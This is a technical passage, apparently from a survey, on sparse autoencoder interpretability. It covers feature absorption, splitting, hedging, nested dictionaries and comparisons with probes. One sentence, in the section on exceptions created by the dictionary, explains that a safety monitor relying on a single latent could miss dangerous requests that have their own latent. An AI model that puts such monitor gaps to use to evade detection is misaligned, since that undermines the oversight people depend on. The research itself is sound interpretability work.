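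TopK causes a particular problem for atypical inputs because whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank interference. Suppose a penguin and a robin both give the "bird" latent a score of 0.9. If latents for ice, swimming and the South Pole score higher on the penguin and fill its k places, the bird latent is inactive for the penguin but active for the robin. BatchTopK loosens this limit during training by applying it across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.

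### Matching latents to concepts

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. The most common way to label one is to collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. This checks the latent's precision, the share of its activations that belong to the concept, but not its recall, the share of the concept's members that activate it. For example, if a latent fires on every robin and sparrow but never on a penguin, its top examples are all birds, so "bird" seems to be an accurate label.

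Tian, Tian and Hu measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the misses.

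The failure rate of about 6% probably underestimates how often latents miss exceptions. If a bird latent never fires on penguins, its 15 examples contain no penguins, and texts written to resemble them probably won't either. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples.

Researchers can also compare a latent with a direction from labelled data, usually by the cosine between the two. High similarity is weak evidence that the latent covers exceptions. In the 90/10 example, where typical members were at (2, 0) and exceptions at (0, 2), the difference of means was (1.8, 0.2). A latent along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.99 with that vector but fires on none of the exceptions.

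Sparse probing, or k-sparse probing, tests a few latents together. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compute for each latent i

dᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over members − mean of fᵢ over non-members|

They then keep the k latents with the largest values and train a logistic probe on only those. Suppose the dictionary in the 90/10 example has one latent along (1, 0) with a value of 1.8 and another along (0, 1) with a value of 0.2. With k = 1, the probe uses only the first latent and misses all ten exceptions, so its accuracy is 95%. With k = 2, its accuracy is 100%. A jump in accuracy as k grows therefore suggests that the dictionary spreads the concept over several latents. In a real dictionary, though, many unrelated latents could have values above 0.2 and be selected before the exceptions' latent. Selecting latents by comparing exceptions directly with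 non-members avoids this.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with low recall for the concept "living room". It identified English texts containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but on French translations its AUROC was only 0.64, and it did not fire at all on the French phrase. A researcher who had seen only English examples would have taken it for a general "living room" latent.

### When a rare case gets a latent

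A simple calculation shows how frequency and sparsity interact. Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction p of activations and adds a vector of length r, perpendicular to everything the other latents can reconstruct. Without a latent of its own, it adds r² to the squared error each time it occurs. With one, it adds only the penalty λ for an extra active latent. The latent's average saving is

p(r² − λ)

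The sparsity penalty thus sets a minimum size. If r² is below λ, adding the latent doesn't reduce the loss, however common the concept is. The dictionary's width, which is its number of latents, sets something closer to a minimum frequency, because there are only enough latents for some of the concepts. With r = 1 and λ = 0.5, a latent for a concept that occurs once in a thousand activations reduces the average loss by 0.0005, a thousand times as much as a latent for one that occurs once in a million. Frequent exceptions such as "went" should therefore get latents in much smaller dictionaries than rare ones such as "strove".

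Evidence from real dictionaries fits this, though little of it measures frequency directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) recounts an early finding by Templeton (2024) that a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. The paper also compares two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) among the 768 in the smaller one.

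Most of these unmatched latents capture information that the smaller dictionary misses. One fires on "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error exceeds the larger one's by about 0.48 when this latent is inactive and by 0.77 when it is active. An analyst with only the smaller dictionary might have concluded that GPT-2 had no feature for the phrase. Likewise, the absence of a penguin latent is poor evidence that the network lacks a penguin feature, unless the dictionary has latents for other things about as rare.

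In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) may have run into the same constraint when they matched latents to the topic tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their method worked better when they ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, mainly because this reduced statistical noise. They suspect that the cutoff also removed topics too rare to have latents.

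The encoder also limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. TopK latents fire in wedge-shaped regions, because a latent is active only when its score is among the k highest, and this suits concepts that differ in angle. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) summarises the group's tests on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents failed to isolate a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the others. TopK had trouble when concepts varied along different numbers of dimensions, since k is the same for every input. The group's design, SpaDE, measures distances from learned reference points and handled both cases.

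Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition for when one ReLU latent, which has a flat boundary, can separate a finite set of a concept's examples from a finite set of other examples. The convex hulls of the two sets must not touch. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. Suppose typical birds lie at 1 and 3 on a line and penguins lie at 2. No single latent can activate at 2 without also activating at 1 or 3. Two latents can identify penguins together if one activates above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because only penguins activate both. Each latent would activate most strongly on typical birds, so its top examples wouldn't make it look like a penguin latent.

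So a penguin at the edge of the bird region is easier to isolate than one in the middle. A cat picture mislabelled "dog" may well sit among ordinary cats, at least in early layers, and be harder to isolate than either penguin. The limit is less severe than this one-dimensional example suggests, because few points in thousands of dimensions are surrounded by others. But it still applies, because SAEs train on billions of activations, many more than the number of dimensions.

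### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when one broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for words that begin with L, and a larger one might have separate latents for capital "L" and lower-case "l". Bricken and colleagues found a real example in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. According to Leask and colleagues, a single base64 latent became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text.

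After a clean split, the narrower latents together cover the whole concept. The two "L" latents would together cover every "L" word, and k-sparse probing with k = 2 would find both. In feature absorption, by contrast, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some members of the concept, whose more specific latents include the general latent's direction.

Because of splitting, a penguin latent does not by itself show that the network treats penguins as exceptions. A dictionary with a million latents may also have one each for robins, owls and sparrows, in which case the penguin latent reflects how finely the dictionary divides birds. A better test is to compare penguins with typical birds that are about as common in the training text and see which get their own latents first as the dictionary grows.

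Wider dictionaries also have less reliable latents. In all seven kinds of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared, latents activated on a smaller share of similar texts, on average, as the dictionary got wider. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In the attention layers of the smallest model, dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than those with 16,000 at the same sparsity. The paper suggests splitting and absorption as possible causes but does not test them.

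### Do dictionaries find the network's own units?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which should not happen if SAEs recover the features a network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. SAEs with the L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

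*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to infrequent surface patterns, such as particular word forms. This is a concern for studying exceptions, because a latent for a rare irregular verb would fit that description and so might not reappear in another run.

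Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents aren't just noise. Different runs can recover the same low-dimensional subspace but learn different directions within it, much as different pairs of truth directions can describe the same plane. It may therefore be more reliable to check whether several runs find the same subspace for irregular verbs than whether they find the same latent for "strove".

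Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concept extraction as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data and the method's assumptions leave only one possible answer. They show that different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same distribution of activations. Choosing between those sets requires stronger assumptions about the concepts or how they combine, because more data can't distinguish them.

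Sparsity can also create latents for combinations that the network represents as separate parts. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

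The same reasoning applies to a network with no penguin coordinate, which represents penguins as "bird" plus four properties shared with other birds. With one latent for each of these five parts, the sparsity penalty for every penguin is 5λ, and a single latent along their sum reduces it to λ. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours adding a penguin latent even though the network has no penguin feature.

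Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first to see how often real latents are combinations. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. With 2,304 parts in total and about four used per latent, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions of 49,152 latents. That is substantial evidence of combination, but almost half of the variance remains unexplained, so the original latents may also contain something the parts don't capture. The second SAE also has a sparsity penalty, so its parts are no more certain to be the network's units than the original latents are.

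### Comparisons with probes and simple baselines

A dictionary could still be useful even if it doesn't match the network's own units. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models. It evaluated how well each method detected the concept in new texts and steered the model toward it. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

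| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the automatic labels. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the probe's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain part of the result. Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering, and asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than any direction in the table.

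AxBench provides little evidence about exceptions. Its test texts included some chosen to be difficult non-members of a concept, such as texts using a related word in a different sense, but none chosen to be atypical members. A latent for birds could therefore have scored very well even if it missed every text about penguins.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They chose tasks and conditions where they expected SAEs to help, including scarce data, wrong labels and rare positive examples. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data. On average, adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not improve results in any of these conditions. SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Combining latents from every word in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the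 standard methods could also use every word.

One of their results does favour SAEs. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a single latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic probe trained on the faulty labels. Ordinary probes could also find the labelling errors, but a latent learned without labels cannot memorise them. Kantamneni and colleagues also caution that probing is an indirect test, and that even a perfect list of the network's features might improve probes only slightly.

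In the most direct reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents by how well their activity matched the Stack Exchange tags and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. This shows that some latents steer well, but an arbitrary concept may not have such a latent, because the method kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

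Liu and Deng add narrower causal evidence. They used the weights of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict which words certain latents promote, then set those latents to zero on texts that strongly activated them. This typically changed the predicted word's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Setting other latents of matched size to zero changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

Research groups were still training and releasing new SAEs in 2026. He et al., for example, released SAEs for three Qwen3 models and used selected latents to make the models refuse requests. But expectations for SAEs have fallen. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a network uses, and Leask et al. advise trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. On either view, a latent for an exception is a candidate for further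 testing, and a stronger one if it reappears in dictionaries trained with different random seeds and widths.

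## Feature absorption: how sparsity creates gaps in general features

A latent that appears in many dictionaries can still be a by-product of the training method, because all sparse autoencoders are trained to use few latents. One such by-product is feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some members of its concept because more specific latents include the general latent's direction. This can make an ordinary member of the concept look like an exception.

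Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones.

### Why one latent is cheaper than two

Let f₁ be the direction of a parent concept (bird) and f₂ the direction of a child concept (penguin). The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the child concept never occurs without the parent. A robin's activation is then f₁, and a penguin's is f₁ + f₂.

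The obvious dictionary has one latent along each direction. On a penguin, both latents have an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. But the penguin latent could instead point along the sum of the two directions. The sum has length √2, so the matching direction of length 1 is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and this latent reconstructs a penguin without any help:

√2 × (f₁ + f₂)/√2 = f₁ + f₂

Its activation is √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct penguins exactly, but the second lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ for every penguin and leaves it unchanged for every robin. (SAEs with an L1 penalty normally hold the decoder columns at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns.)

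This saving requires the bird latent to be inactive on penguins. An encoder row of f₁ − f₂ achieves that:

(f₁ − f₂) · f₁ = 1
(f₁ − f₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − 1 = 0

The bird latent's decoder column is still exactly f₁. The gap is in the encoder, so a researcher who compares the decoder column with a difference of means for "bird" could find a perfect match and miss the gap.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily between the first dictionary and the second. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with an encoder row of f₁ − δf₂ for the bird latent and a decoder column along f₂ + δf₁ for the penguin latent. If the columns have length 1, the activations on a penguin add up to

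(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The total is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The published proof leaves the column length free, so its total falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same. Training can reach absorption through small steps that each lower the loss. The proof assumes features of constant strength and compares only dictionaries of this one form, so it doesn't show that every SAE ends up with full absorption.

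Other kinds of sparsity have the same effect. Absorption lowers a penalty on the number of active latents from 2λ to λ. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the k places for another latent, which can then reduce the reconstruction error.

More general theories agree. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when concepts form a hierarchy, training can settle on a solution with absorption. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the other three dog breeds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning recovers features stably if turning one feature off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. "Bird" and "penguin" break this condition because an activation without "bird" can't contain "penguin".

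### A toy model with known features

Chanin and colleagues first built artificial activations from four features they defined, so that they had known features to check against. Each feature was a direction in a 50-dimensional space, perpendicular to the other three. Feature 0 was on in 25% of activations, and features 1, 2 and 3 were each on in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

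When the four features turned on independently, the SAE recovered each one with its own latent. In a second test, feature 1 was still on in 5% of all activations, but only when feature 0 was also on. The decoder column for feature 0 stayed correct, but its latent was now active only when feature 0 was on and feature 1 was off. The decoder column for feature 1 became a mixture of features 0 and 1. Features 2 and 3, which were still independent, kept their correct latents.

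Feature 1 was present in a fifth of the cases where feature 0 occurred, so the latent for feature 0 did not activate in those cases. The researchers had put feature 0 into each of them at full strength.

Varying the strength of the parent (feature 0) from one activation to the next produced partial absorption, in which the parent's latent activates weakly instead of staying off when the child is present. The parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent was on alone. With the child also on, its activation was 0.22 when both features were at strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A single latent can add parent and child only in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent has to supply any of the parent's strength that the child's latent leaves out.

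Partial absorption also occurred when the hierarchy was imperfect. When feature 1 appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 with both features on. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a larger set of 12 features with no L1 penalty also showed clear absorption.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using first letters, a concept with an indisputable label for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the residual stream at that word and trained a logistic probe for each of the 26 letters. They then searched Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs released by Google DeepMind, for the latent whose encoder row was closest to each probe.

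No SAE's letter latents matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. SAEs with few active latents per input tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

One dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active at once, contained a latent for "starts with S", number 6510. This latent had an F1 score of 0.81 and was active on most S-words. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, was active instead.

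Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributes about as much of the S direction there as latent 6510, the general latent, does on other words.

The researchers then tested whether the model's answer depended on this contribution. They removed one latent at a time and measured the change in

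m = score of the correct letter − average score of the other 25 letters

Removing latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. That result alone doesn't show which part of latent 1085 matters, because the latent presumably also carries the word's meaning and identity. They therefore projected the probe direction p out of its decoder column d:

d′ = d − (d · p)p

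Removing this remainder, which is nearly all of the latent, did not significantly change the model's answer, so the answer depended on the small component along the general S direction.

This is good evidence, though only for one word, that the general signal persisted at "short" and that the model used it to produce the right letter. The probe's success is weaker evidence than the ablation, because the probe could have partly memorised the word if it had seen variants such as "Short" in training.

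Absorption may make steering less reliable. In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by setting the original letter's latent to zero and another letter's latent to its average activation. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Absorption would explain the uneven results, because setting a latent to zero does nothing on a word where it is already zero, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

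### How to measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a general measure, the absorption rate. They calculate it for each letter in three steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, starting from the best single latent and adding another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This avoids counting a clean split as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive.
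3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on these words. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The rate is then

absorption rate = number of absorbed words / number of words the probe classifies correctly

For example, suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S-words. If the main latents are all inactive on 100 of them, and a single latent dominates on 60 of those 100, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 40 are either other kinds of failure or absorption that the measure can't detect.

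The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that nearby values give similar results. The cosine threshold is so low that many unrelated latents would pass it, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine about 0.02 away from zero. The ablation requirement is much stricter. In most of the cases the researchers detected, the absorbing latent's cosine was between 0.05 and 0.15.

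The measure probably underestimates absorption. It doesn't count cases where several latents share the general direction or where the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter from the word to the position where the model answers. Removing a latent at the word then has little effect, whether or not it absorbed anything.

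Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Each active latent contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder column with the probe direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total of all other latents that contribute positively. If M is less than the whole activation's projection onto the probe direction, the word's score is

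absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is 0. The final result is the average score over all words that the probe classifies correctly. In the toy example of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent direction, so the child's latent must have supplied about 0.78 if the reconstruction was accurate. The SAEBench score is then about 0.78, while the original measure would count no absorption because the parent's latent was still active.

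The broader measure can instead overcount absorption. With dozens of latents active at once, some will overlap slightly with the probe direction by chance, and SAEBench sets no minimum overlap for a latent to count. Even a dictionary without absorption would therefore probably score above zero. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

Some researchers therefore also report a stricter measure, full absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed only if the main latents are essentially zero and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the projection. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which is closer to the case of birds and penguins, though most published measurements still concern spelling.

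### Absorption by width, sparsity and model

Absorption increases with the width of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found higher rates in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that absorption scores worsened between 4,000 and 65,000 latents in every design. The change was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these SAEs absorb less with five nested levels than with three. In Gemma Scope, absorption continues to increase up to a million latents.

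Both groups also found more absorption in sparser SAEs, which have fewer active latents per input. Allowing many active latents doesn't solve the problem, because the letter latents then tend to be active on too many wrong words.

The derivation above explains both trends. A latent for "short" can absorb the S direction only if the dictionary is wide enough to include that latent, and with a stronger sparsity penalty, absorption lowers the loss by more. This complicates research on exceptions, because a wider dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for penguins but also more likely to have a bird latent that does not activate on them.

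Two papers mainly about other topics give figures for particular models. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) studied how deleting some of a model's weights affects SAEs, and measured the intact models for comparison. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared three SAE designs, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Model and layers | Source | Mean absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0–8 | Gupte and colleagues | 6.7% |
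| Gemma-2-2B, layers 9–17 | Gupte and colleagues | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 18–25 | Gupte and colleagues | 12.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | *AbsTopK* | 24–27% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | *AbsTopK* | 30–32% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all layers tested | Gupte and colleagues | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B, three layers | Gupte and colleagues | 42.9% |

For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, one paper's absorption scores are about four times the other's. The network is the same, so the difference must come from the dictionaries or from details of the scoring. The high score for Mistral-7B may likewise reflect its SAEs more than the model. An absorption score describes a particular dictionary, so it can't be used to estimate how many exceptions a network stores separately.

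Very small models are harder to assess. *AbsTopK* gives scores of 46–53% for Pythia-70M, but Gupte and colleagues left that model out of their absorption results because it doesn't represent enough first letters for a valid test.

### The HiPACE threshold

Another result about "absorption" concerns a different event, in which the children disappear into the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when it is cheaper for a dictionary to represent a whole family of concepts by the parent direction alone. In their model, each child has the vector

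uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the parent direction, rᵢ is a direction belonging only to that child, and α measures how distinctive the children are. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If k children are present at once, the activation is kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs this exactly with k active latents. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, the cost is λk. A dictionary with only a parent latent reconstructs kv. It pays λ once but leaves a squared error of α²k. The two costs are equal at

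λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this threshold, the parent-only dictionary has a lower loss. With α = 0.5 and k = 2, the threshold is λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the loss is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.1 with only the parent latent.

With k = 1 there is no threshold, because either dictionary uses one latent and only the child's latent gives an exact reconstruction. In this model, dropping the penguin latent can therefore be worthwhile only if several birds appear in the same activation.

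The two kinds of absorption lead to opposite mistakes. In the kind Chanin and colleagues describe, the penguin latent is active but the bird latent is not, so a penguin appears not to be a bird. The HiPACE kind has only a bird latent, which makes a penguin look like any other bird. The dictionary that HiPACE treats as free of absorption is close to what Chanin and colleagues call full absorption, because every child latent contains the parent direction v and no parent latent is active.

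An appendix to *HiPACE* acknowledges that its theorem doesn't predict the gaps in the first-letter experiments. (It describes those gaps as a child latent skipping some members of a concept, but it is the parent latent that skips them.)

In artificial data, the formula for the threshold predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. This was largely a check on the algebra, because the test compared the same two quantities as the formula. In trained TopK SAEs, the prediction held in 12 of 16 settings.

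The results for a real model, Pythia-160M, are less straightforward. The researchers preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and a measure of absorption, but found +0.41. They traced the failure to differences in family size and developed a new measure on 50 families of related words. On families not used to develop it, the new measure gave correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. Testing on new families makes this result more credible than an ordinary after-the-fact analysis, but it covers only one small model. The analysis also uses family size in place of the quantity in the theorem, the number of children active at once.

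### Exceptions created by the dictionary

"Short" is an exception only in the dictionary, where a latent for that word has absorbed the general "starts with S" direction. The model spells the word correctly, and a linear probe can still detect its first letter.

The two small networks described earlier show why active latents alone can't reveal what happens with penguins. Both put robins at (1, 0), but the first puts penguins at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 1). Absorption in the first network and ordinary dictionary learning in the second lead to these latents:

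| | Penguins at (1, 1) | Penguins at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird latent, encoder row | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Bird latent, decoder column | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Penguin latent, decoder column | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Active on robins | bird latent only | bird latent only |
| Active on penguins | penguin latent only | penguin latent only |

The last two rows are identical, so a separate penguin latent and an inactive bird latent are not evidence that the network has separated penguins from birds. The penguin latent's decoder column does distinguish the two cases, because it includes the bird direction only in the first network.

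In a real model, this check has to take the latent's activation into account. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12, but its activation is so large that the product of the two is not negligible compared with what the general latent contributes on ordinary members. Absorption also gives the bird latent's encoder row a negative penguin component that its decoder column lacks. This difference is another clue, though Chanin and colleagues caution that encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons.

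The derivation doesn't require the child to be atypical, so a latent for robins could absorb the bird direction just as a latent for penguins could. If a bird latent doesn't activate on penguins, a researcher should check, as a control, whether it also fails to activate on common birds that have their own latents. If it does fail on them, the gap probably has nothing to do with penguins being unusual.

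A probe on the raw activations is a more direct test, provided its training data leaves out the exceptions. Results from other fields also suggest that single latents can miss information that probes recover. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examined a model that predicts protein structures. For strands, a common structural element, a probe had an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. But a probe trained on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance on such structures in the main part of the model, so the dictionary kept most of the information but spread it over many latents.

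A combination of latents can still detect a concept less accurately than a linear classifier on the original activations. On a set of photographs, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report an F1 score of about 0.998 for the classifier, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents and 0.752 for the best combination of ReLU latents. The classifier had more supervision, which may account for part of the difference. Neither study tested for absorption, so these results show only that an inactive latent is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

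For the same reason, a safety monitor that uses a single latent to detect dangerous requests could miss a type of dangerous request that has its own latent, even where a probe along the general direction would catch it.

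## Dictionaries designed for general and specific concepts together

Because of absorption, a bird latent can be inactive on a penguin even if the network still represents the penguin as a bird. Several research groups have redesigned the SAE so that general latents stay active on every example of their concept. Some change what each part of the dictionary has to reconstruct, and others tie specific latents to general ones. If these designs worked perfectly, a bird latent that was inactive on penguins would be good evidence that the network had dropped the bird signal.

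### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before it. If the sizes are m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the loss is a sum over the sizes m:

loss = Σ (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λ S_m)

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and S_m measures how active those latents are. TopK and BatchTopK versions don't need S_m. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to include one for penguins, so it has to reconstruct penguins with general latents such as "bird".

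Suppose the inner dictionary has only a bird latent, the outer one adds a penguin latent, and each dictionary's loss is its squared error plus λ for each active latent. A penguin's activation is (1, 1) along the bird and penguin directions. If both latents are active on it, the inner dictionary has an error of 1 and the outer one has no error, so the total loss is 1 + 3λ. If the penguin latent has absorbed the bird direction and only that latent is active, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2, so the total is 2 + λ. Absorption therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above 0.5, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so for any positive λ.

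*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent for female words that still activated on "Lily".

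Nesting protects a general latent only from latents that enter at a later level. If the bird and penguin latents enter together, every term of the loss includes both or neither, and absorption again lowers the loss. Drawing new level sizes at each training step would separate most pairs some of the time, and the paper did this in its toy experiment. For Gemma-2-2B it used fixed sizes, which scored slightly better. The smallest level had 2,048 latents, so a concept as narrow as "bird" could share a level with more specific concepts such as "penguin".

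A nested dictionary can also keep the general latent and lose the specific one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues calculate that once the smallest dictionary has fixed a latent on the parent direction, a child concept's own latent lowers the loss only if α² is greater than λ, where α measures how distinctive the child is. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, α² is 0.25, so a penguin would activate only the bird latent.

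### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a problem specific to narrow dictionaries. When a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, it mixes part of one into the latent for the other.

Suppose four-fifths of birds are robins at (1, 0) and one-fifth are penguins at (1, 1), and the dictionary has a single latent. If the latent points along (1, 0), the average squared error per bird is 0.20. Tilting it to (0.97, 0.23) lowers the error to 0.15, because the gain on penguins outweighs the small loss on robins. In a toy SAE trained with these proportions, the latent's component along the child feature (here, penguin) was about a quarter of its component along the parent feature (bird). The tilted latent activates at 0.97 on robins and 1.20 on penguins, so ranking by activation would place penguins above robins as examples of birds.

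A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. A stronger penalty can help when two features tend to occur together but don't always. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent gains a negative component instead.

Absorption subtracts the penguin direction from the bird latent's encoder row, while hedging adds it to both the encoder row and the decoder column. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, and gets worse as dictionaries get narrower. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption but increase hedging, because they are narrow dictionaries.

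To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the original decoder columns had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was still present at 65,536.

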